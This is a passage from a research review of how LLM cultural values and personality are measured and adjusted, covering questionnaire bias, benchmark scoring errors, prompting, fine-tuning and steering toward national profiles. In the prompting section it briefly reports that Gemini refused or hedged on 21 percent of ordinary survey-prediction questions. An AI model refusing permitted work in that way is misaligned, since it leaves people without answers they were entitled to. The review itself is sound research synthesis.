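A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would call Model A far more neurotic than Model B, and would reach the opposite conclusion using only the reverse-keyed items. When the researcher uses both, the models' estimated traits are the same.

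Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The bias was also often large in absolute terms, which these percentages alone don't show. Even a small bias would explain most of the variation if developers had trained all models to have nearly the same personality. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. On average, commercial models had about half as much bias as open-weight ones, but still more than the average person.

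A high Cronbach's alpha, the usual evidence of reliability, doesn't show that a model's answers reflect a stable trait. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, alpha for the models was 0.85 to 0.96 when all or nearly all items ran in the same direction, but around zero or below when forward and reverse items were balanced. A high alpha on a one-directional questionnaire may therefore mean only that each model consistently favors one end of the scale.

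Meyer and colleagues didn't test cultural values, but by the same reasoning, a constant bias in a model's answers should distort scores on the MFQ-2 more than scores on Hofstede's questionnaire. The MFQ-2's items all run in one direction, whereas Hofstede's formulas cancel out a constant bias.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presented the answer options in both orders for four questionnaires on values and personality. Averaging the answers from the two orders can cancel a model's tendency to choose the first option, but not a tendency to choose "very much like me" wherever it appears.

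### Stable rankings and shifting scores

The most favorable evidence comes from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash generated short scenarios, which three experts screened. Each of the final 224 has two defensible options, and a model's score is the share of times it chooses the more secular or emancipative one. The 20 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models.

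Didenko and colleagues then checked whether the models stayed in the same order under different conditions. The table gives the average rank correlation between conditions. The numbers in brackets are the correlations that a perfectly stable order would typically produce. They are below 1 for theme and role because each theme and role has its own scenarios.

| What changed | Obedient to emancipative | Sacred to secular |
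|---|---|---|
| Randomness setting (11 models) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| English or Russian (11 models) | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Theme, such as family or work | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role, such as adviser or judge | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

The order was more stable than chance would produce in every case, but the scores changed a lot. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57 percent of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behavior. Some of this gap may come from the scenarios, which differed between roles.

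These results are consistent with the other studies, because a change of role can move all models toward secular values without changing which one is most secular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. On the emancipative axis, the Russian model T-Lite ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another.

Cultural alignment benchmarks compare a model's score with a country's, so the scores themselves must be stable, not just the ranking of models. If a new prompt shifts every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the distances between the models' scores and Finland's or Jordan's change.

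The stable ranking may also partly reflect a tendency to pick the second option. Didenko and colleagues never reversed the order of the options in the main study, and of the 141 scenarios whose direction they could identify automatically, 129 listed the secular or emancipative option second. A model with this tendency would rank high in every role and both languages. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but there is no record of its size or the models it used. Didenko and colleagues also didn't test rewording, which caused much of the instability in the other studies.

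The same objection applies to their experiments on models' internal workings. In four open-weight models, they calculated the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of choice, then added it to the model's activity while it was answering. This reversed between 50 and 100 percent of choices. It may have changed something like a value, but may also have pushed the model toward the second option.

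### Answering as someone else

Cultural prompting also requires the model to imitate people from a named country. Khan and colleagues tested this with the same 180 questions and 15 countries. With an ordinary instruction, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other. When software optimized the prompt using half of the questions and the human answers to them, the ratio was still 1.94. A country's answers were therefore generally closer to another country's than to the model's imitation.

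In Tao and colleagues' study, naming a country did bring models' answers closer to that country's for most countries. Both results can be true, because a model's answers can move toward Egypt's and still be further from them than Jordan's are. The models also had to choose one option, while a country's average can fall between two, so a gap can remain even when the imitation is good.

Khan and colleagues also asked whether alignment on a few of Hofstede's dimensions predicts alignment on the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on some of the dimensions, then compared these groups with those based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models' answers and the human data. Separate dimensions are supposed to measure different things, so this is hardly a defect of the models. However, a model that matches Japan on individualism may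 not match it on any other dimension.

Imitating individual people is harder still. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work as those people. They scored each set of answers from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the human data, including the relationships between questions. In the first version of the study, GPT-5.4-mini scored highest at 0.714, slightly ahead of a statistical imitation that used no language model.

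That ranking depended on a scoring error. Thirteen questions were reverse-keyed, such as one about usually resisting new ideas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had reversed the people's answers to these questions but not the models'. On the question about new ideas, people averaged 1.86 before reversal and 4.14 after. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, so it appeared to differ from people by more than two points when the actual difference was about 0.1.

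In October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, reported corrected results:

| | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, score | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, rank | 1st of 37 | 10th of 36 |
| Best model | GPT-5.4-mini, 0.714 | MiniMax M3, 0.813 |
| Statistical imitation | 0.688 | 0.927, or 0.824 if built only from other people's answers |
| GPT-5.4-mini's tendency to agree, compared with people | +1.29 standard deviations | +0.21 standard deviations |

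The statistical imitation's score rose because a separate error had left part of it out. The correction to the last row also used a better measure of agreement. The main conclusion, that models can't simply replace human respondents, became stronger, but the ranking of models did not hold up, and neither did the claim that GPT-5.4-mini agrees far more than people do.

The October study added 11 newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 0.510 and came last of 47, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.606 and came 43rd. They had little or no opportunity to reason before answering, and the overall score is too noisy to rank the best models against people. In one comparison, a second group of 100 real employees scored 0.79 while the best model scored 0.84. The results therefore don't prove that newer models are worse at this, but they give no sign that newer releases have solved the problem.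 The study also tested imitation rather than the models' own answers. The studies by Khan and colleagues, Nguyen and Ahmad, Meyer and colleagues, and Didenko and colleagues didn't include GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't show how stable these two models' own answers are.

Part of the difficulty is that a person's profile is a weak predictor of their answers. A statistical model given details such as an employee's age, education and job predicted that employee's answers only 1 percent better than other employees' answers did. A prompt that names only a country gives a language model even less information.

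### From answers to behavior

Even stable answers would be of limited use if they were unrelated to what a model does. *STONIC* (2026) compared models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values with the values expressed in text the models wrote about concrete situations. The median rank correlation across 14 comparisons was 0.037, so the order of a model's values on the questionnaire was almost unrelated to their order in its writing.

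The leading values also changed with the task. They were conformity and benevolence in one multiple-choice format, but benevolence and security in free text. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because the programs used to identify the values in each text didn't fully agree. The result is also based on few comparisons and only open-weight models.

Didenko and colleagues cite two other tests that found weak correlations. Shen and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between models' measured values and their ratings of matching actions, though some were negative or not significant. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' values and their choices in a donation task. The donation task is closer to behavior than the ratings are, since rating an action is still a kind of questionnaire.

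Unreliable measurement could hide a stronger link between the questionnaire and the donation task. If both had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.5, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.6. But correcting for unreliability can't turn a correlation of 0.037 into a strong one unless the measurements are almost pure noise, in which case the questionnaire would be useless for prediction.

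Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers can also be poor predictors of how they rank values in concrete situations. So a model may have consistent tendencies even if its questionnaire answers are only weakly linked to its advice. But a developer who wants to know how a model will advise users in Egypt or Japan needs to test its advice directly.

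## Setting a model's behavior by region

Developers can adapt a model to a country by naming the country in a prompt, training the model on survey answers, or altering its internal activity while it answers. Researchers have tried all three, and mostly judge success by whether the model's questionnaire answers move closer to those of people in that country. These results are weak evidence about the advice a user would get, but they give some idea of how far each method can shift a model and what damage it does.

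### Naming a country in the prompt

A prompt needs no new data, because the model relies on what it learned about the country in training. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a model's answer was from the spread of people's answers. For a plain question in English, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced this distance. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from those of people in the country.

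| Model | Local language, no country named | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how such a person would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

A regional setting in a chatbot is most like the second column of numbers, where the prompt gives the user's country but doesn't ask the model to play a role. Telling GPT-5.4 the country removed about 2 percent of the distance, while asking it to predict a local person's answer removed 21 percent. GPT-5.4 therefore has more information about what people in these countries think than it uses when given only the user's country.

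Even the best prompts left most of the distance between the models' answers and people's answers. Some of that distance was unavoidable because each model gave a single answer while people disagreed. If half of a country says yes and half says no, either answer is 0.5 away. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and on democracy. Gemini refused or hedged on 21 percent of the prediction questions, so its result is less complete than the others.

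The first column of numbers casts doubt on the idea that users get local values just by writing in their own language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found much the same with older models. OpenAI's models became better at Danish, Dutch and Portuguese from one version to the next, but the opinions they expressed in those languages didn't reliably move closer to the speakers' own. In Google's Gemma models, language ability and closeness to speakers' opinions did improve together.

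### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. Each example included a short description of a real respondent, with details such as age, religion and position on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The model then predicted people's answers to six questions it hadn't trained on.

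The large model, which was given a personal description of every respondent, chose the right answer 57.9 percent of the time, up from 49.7 percent before training. Always picking the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 percent. A small table of each country's most common answer would have beaten the model, with 63.2 percent, though this comparison is a little unfair to the model because the table uses the test answers.

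The model's answers also varied too little. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means they varied equally. Training lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. It was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the WEIRD countries in the sample but only 0.11 for Nigeria.

A description explains only part of why people differ, so even the best guesses based on it vary less than people do. If the descriptions explained a quarter of the variance, the best guesses would have half the spread. Sampling at random from the model's estimated probabilities should restore the missing variation, but it raised the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51. The model's probabilities therefore greatly understated how much people with similar descriptions differ in their views.

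Most of the loss happened before the survey training. A related model had a ratio of 1.22 after its initial training on text, and the first stage of ordinary post-training cut this to 0.59. A finished chatbot therefore already underestimates disagreement before a developer trains it on surveys.

### Tuning toward Hofstede scores

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists that a search program has chosen directly, so it doesn't correspond to any words. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues, 2025) used soft prompts of ten lists each. The model answered Hofstede's VSM 2013 questionnaire with several candidate prompts, and the program kept and recombined those that brought the six scores closest to a country's published profile.

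This reduced the error in 15 of 16 pairs of model and country. For Llama 3.2 3B and Saudi Arabia, the average error per dimension fell from 37 points to 8. However, the program had optimized the prompts on the same questions that Masoud and colleagues used to measure this improvement. On indexes from the World Values Survey, which the program hadn't used, giving the model a few written examples of the culture worked better than the optimized prompts in 9 of the 16 pairs.

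The Saudi target came from the 2021 profile by Almutairi and colleagues, which differs from Hofstede's by 23 points on individualism and 38 on indulgence. The prompt's remaining error is much smaller than these differences, so a developer would gain more from finding out which profile is right than from tuning the prompt further.

Tuning a model to match a country's scores can also make its answers much worse. Of 15 trial runs for China, the run that came closest to the Chinese scores did worst when three language models compared its replies with the untuned model's. It scored 10 out of 100, where 50 means no difference. Masoud and colleagues suspect the search was unstable. Their scoring could also have hidden the problem, because it counted any reply that didn't fit the answer format as a neutral 3.

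### Steering a model's internal activity

Didenko and colleagues reversed models' choices with activation steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in the direction of one kind of answer while it processes a question. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to steer three small models toward the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They used 300 scenarios to find the directions and another 300 to test them.

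For every unit the models moved along the intended axis, they also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474 between countries. But if the two axes have similar spreads, that correlation implies a side movement of about 0.47, so the two kinds of values are more tightly linked in the models than across countries. This makes it hard to steer a model toward the values of a country that is secular but concerned with survival, as many formerly communist countries are.

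Combining steering with a detailed country prompt brought the models closer to most targets. It reduced the side movement to 0.53 in one model but barely changed it in the other two. It also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test from 61 to 53 percent.

Using one steering direction per country is even cruder. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested this for comparison and explains the result by saying that one fixed direction can't match a target with six attributes.

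### What one-sided training does to a model

Suppose a developer trains a regional model to give collectivist advice. Some users in the region will want individualist advice and may ask for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such a model can still give individualist advice.

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday choices that GPT-4 wrote and students checked. Each choice has two reasonable options at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. For each dimension, they trained two copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one toward each end. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of training.

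With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to take the other side. In most failures, they could no longer recognize which option matched the view in the instruction, so they weren't simply refusing. Training Llama 3.1 only to match options to views then raised both recognition and instruction-following from near zero to over 90 percent, and the model largely kept its trained default. Some of this recovery may come from practice with similar wording, because the recognition questions resembled the instructions.

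The mathematics of reward training explains how even a small majority can take over. If every answer on one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other, then

odds of the favored side after training ≥ odds before training × *e*^(*β*Δ)

where *β* is larger the more freely training lets the model depart from its starting point. Suppose that 55 percent of a region's raters prefer the collectivist answer. The standard way of turning preferences into rewards gives that answer an advantage of ln(55/45), or 0.20. If *β* is 10 and the model originally gave each answer half the time, it will now give the collectivist one 88 percent of the time.

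Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims, so deployed models may lose much less. But a company that trained a separate model toward each country's score would come close to repeating their experiment.

### A user in Japan

Suppose a woman in Osaka writes that her father wants her to leave her job and take over the family restaurant. She asks whether she should refuse.

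Hofstede's original individualism score for Japan was 46, which makes the country collectivist by The Culture Factor's rule of thumb, where the dividing line is 50. If a developer relied on that score, the model would lean toward the father. With the newer score of 62, it would lean toward the daughter, even though the family is the same.

A model couldn't use either number as a weight in giving advice. A score of 62 shows where Japan stands relative to other countries, not that 62 percent of Japanese people would refuse or that a parent's wish should count for 38 percent of a decision. More specific research fits the daughter's situation better. In the 33-country study of self-construal, the Japanese samples scored among the highest on making one's own decisions. In the four-society study that included Japan, people gave self-direction far more weight than conformity in choices about their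 own lives. But these are averages too, and most of the variation in values is within countries.

The score also can't reveal whether she would like to run a restaurant, whether her father is ill, or whether a brother would gladly do it. She may even have decided already and want help telling him. Much of what would help her is local all the same:

| What the model adapts | For this user | Who can supply it |
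|---|---|---|
| Law | Japan's Civil Code makes parents and children responsible for supporting each other, but not for running each other's businesses | Lawyers and published statutes |
| Local facts | What it takes to sell or close a small restaurant in Osaka | Public agencies, trade associations |
| Language and etiquette | How to decline a father's request politely in Japanese | Native speakers |
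| Value judgment | How much his wish should count against hers | The user |

The developer can check the first three rows for errors, and a wrong answer there is wrong for every user in Japan. In the last row, the right answer varies by user.

Etiquette and judgment overlap. A reply that opens with the father's sacrifices reads differently from one that opens with the daughter's career, even if both contain the same facts. Dierking and colleagues count such choices, including which views a model mentions at all, as part of its default perspective. A rule that lets developers adapt only tone therefore doesn't keep values out completely.

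### What developers and governments do

OpenAI's localization policy contains such a rule. If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave out information, each affected ChatGPT reply is supposed to state what kind is missing and why. The policy doesn't explain how the company would identify a country's norms and values. It doesn't mention Hofstede's dimensions, the World Values Survey, or any other measure of culture.

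OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to limit localization in the same way, but doesn't require it. A travel or counseling app could put a country's individualism score in its standing instructions if it followed the usage policies and the rules that no developer can change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec*, but the listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, not localization.

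OpenAI says governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us" and want more than translation. The company sells such projects, so its account is not neutral. The only pilot it names is for students in Estonia.

Teams that build their own models for a language or region often continue training an existing model on local text. Masoud and colleagues cite examples for Persian, Arabic, Irish and Southeast Asian languages. This method requires a lot of text but no country scores. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect local values, since even DeepSeek's models expressed values closer to those of the United States than to those of China.

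### Whether a model should mirror a population

The argument for mirroring starts with the defaults that every model has. Some set of values will shape the reply when a student in Amman asks about marriage. GPT-4o's survey answers were close to Finland's and far from Jordan's, and Jordanians had no say in that. Mirroring would at least base the model's values on what Jordanians said in a national survey, rather than on the preferences of a company in San Francisco.

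But survey respondents didn't agree to this use of their answers either. They told an interviewer what they consider important or justifiable, not how software should advise their neighbors. Someone may want children to learn obedience and still object to a chatbot that urges a grown woman to obey her father. An average of such answers describes a population, but it doesn't give a developer the authority that a vote or a public consultation might.

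A second difficulty is how to treat users whose views are in the minority in their country. Suppose 80 percent of a country's users hold one view and 20 percent hold the opposite, and the model can't tell who is who. If it always takes the majority's side, it matches 80 percent of users but never the minority. If it takes each side as often as people do, it matches only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Reproducing the country's full range of opinion gives the minority some answers that match their view, but it also often gives people on both sides advice that fits someone else.

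Regional settings can also harden stereotypes. Masoud and colleagues warn that their own method carries this risk, and they recommend letting users opt out of cultural prompts and never assigning them identity labels. Ziaei's results make the concern more serious, because the trained model flattened the differences among Nigerians' opinions much more than those among the opinions of people in WEIRD countries. Regional settings may therefore give the crudest portrayals of the populations they are meant to serve better.

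The most fundamental objection is that a belief can be common and still be wrong. One of Ziaei's six test questions, Q189 in the World Values Survey, asks whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. A sociologist has good reason to want a model that accurately predicts the answers in every country, but no one should want a model to base its advice to a frightened woman on those answers.

Defenders of mirroring can reply that they would apply it only where reasonable people disagree, and would exempt human rights, as OpenAI's red lines do. That limit is sensible, but someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. The survey average can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether that average is acceptable. So even a developer who wants to impose no values has to choose some before deciding where to mirror.

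A model can avoid most of these problems by using country data to predict people's reactions. It can tell the woman in Osaka how her relatives are likely to react without treating that reaction as the right answer. This respects local norms as facts she has to live with. It also suits what the models can do, since three of the four that Wedgwood and colleagues tested came closest to people's answers when predicting them. Her father may be as untypical as she is, so the model should still state how uncertain its prediction is.

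### Asking people what they want from a model

Researchers can show people a model's replies and ask which they prefer, instead of inferring their preferences from value surveys. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, which contains ratings from 1,500 participants in 75 countries who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each rating is linked to the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagreed with whom. But PRISM averages 20 participants per country, far too few to describe a nation, and the participants were online workers who wrote almost entirely in English.

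The Community Alignment dataset, by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, covers fewer places in more depth. People in five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) made almost 200,000 comparisons of model replies. The same team surveyed 15,000 people in those countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 models did. People can't express a preference for something different if all the replies are similar, so the team generated more varied ones. The dataset still leaves out most of the world, including all of Africa and East Asia.

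OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares such preferences with the company's rules for its models, the *Model Spec*. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts on which opinions differ. A model then ranked the same replies according to the *Model Spec*, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. Participants disagreed with the rules most on political and sexual content and on criticism of pseudoscience.

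OpenAI made the final decision on the changes this suggested, adopting some and rejecting others. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each, and everyone had to read English. The company also concedes that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests it might one day offer several.

### Matching disagreement instead of the average

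Other researchers also use surveys but try to reproduce the full distribution of answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained seven models to predict what share of a country chooses each option. The researchers also replaced the country's name with another at random, which is a useful check because a model that has learned something about countries should then do worse.

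Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target to reward training. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training balances this against the reward:

new share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1−*α*) × (target share)^*α*

where *α* runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which enforces it fully. If ordinary training would produce a 95 to 5 split, the target is 60 to 40 and *α* is 0.5, the result is about 84 to 16. In two early experiments with a small model, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target. That is promising but thin evidence, and an attempt by Ziaei went badly. Rewarding a small model for matching the spread of survey answers left it with only 21 percent of the human spread, compared with 73 percent before.

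Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, asks whether a group shares one set of answers in the first place. The method compares every respondent's answers with everyone else's. People who agree with the rest get a high "competence" score, and their answers count for more:

consensus answer = sum of (competence × answer) / sum of competence

If nine people with a competence of 0.8 answer 4 and three with a competence of 0.2 answer 1, the ordinary average is 3.25, but the consensus answer is 3.77. Weighting answers by competence makes sense for matters of shared knowledge, such as which plants are edible. It is more troubling for values, because a person who sincerely disagrees counts as less competent.

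Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries, including Japan, and to ten language models. They left out Hofstede's scores because those are national averages and the method needs individuals' answers. On religious values, the models' consensus matched people's on 80 to 100 percent of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people do. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another too much, and their consensus matched people's on only 36 to 48 percent of questions.

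Part of this excess agreement may come from the study's design. The 60 sets of model answers for each country came from ten models, each given six prompts, and a model's answers tend to be similar across prompts. Most of the models were also old or small. Still, the method distinguishes between getting a population's view wrong and getting it right but missing how many people disagree. A comparison of averages would mix up these two failures.

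A more direct approach is to use each person's values instead of their country. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) finds a steering direction for each of Schwartz's basic values and adds the directions for the values that matter to a particular person. This accommodates people whose values aren't typical of their country, but it depends on their questionnaire answers. In Yao and colleagues' study, such profiles predicted people's priorities in concrete situations hardly better than guessing.
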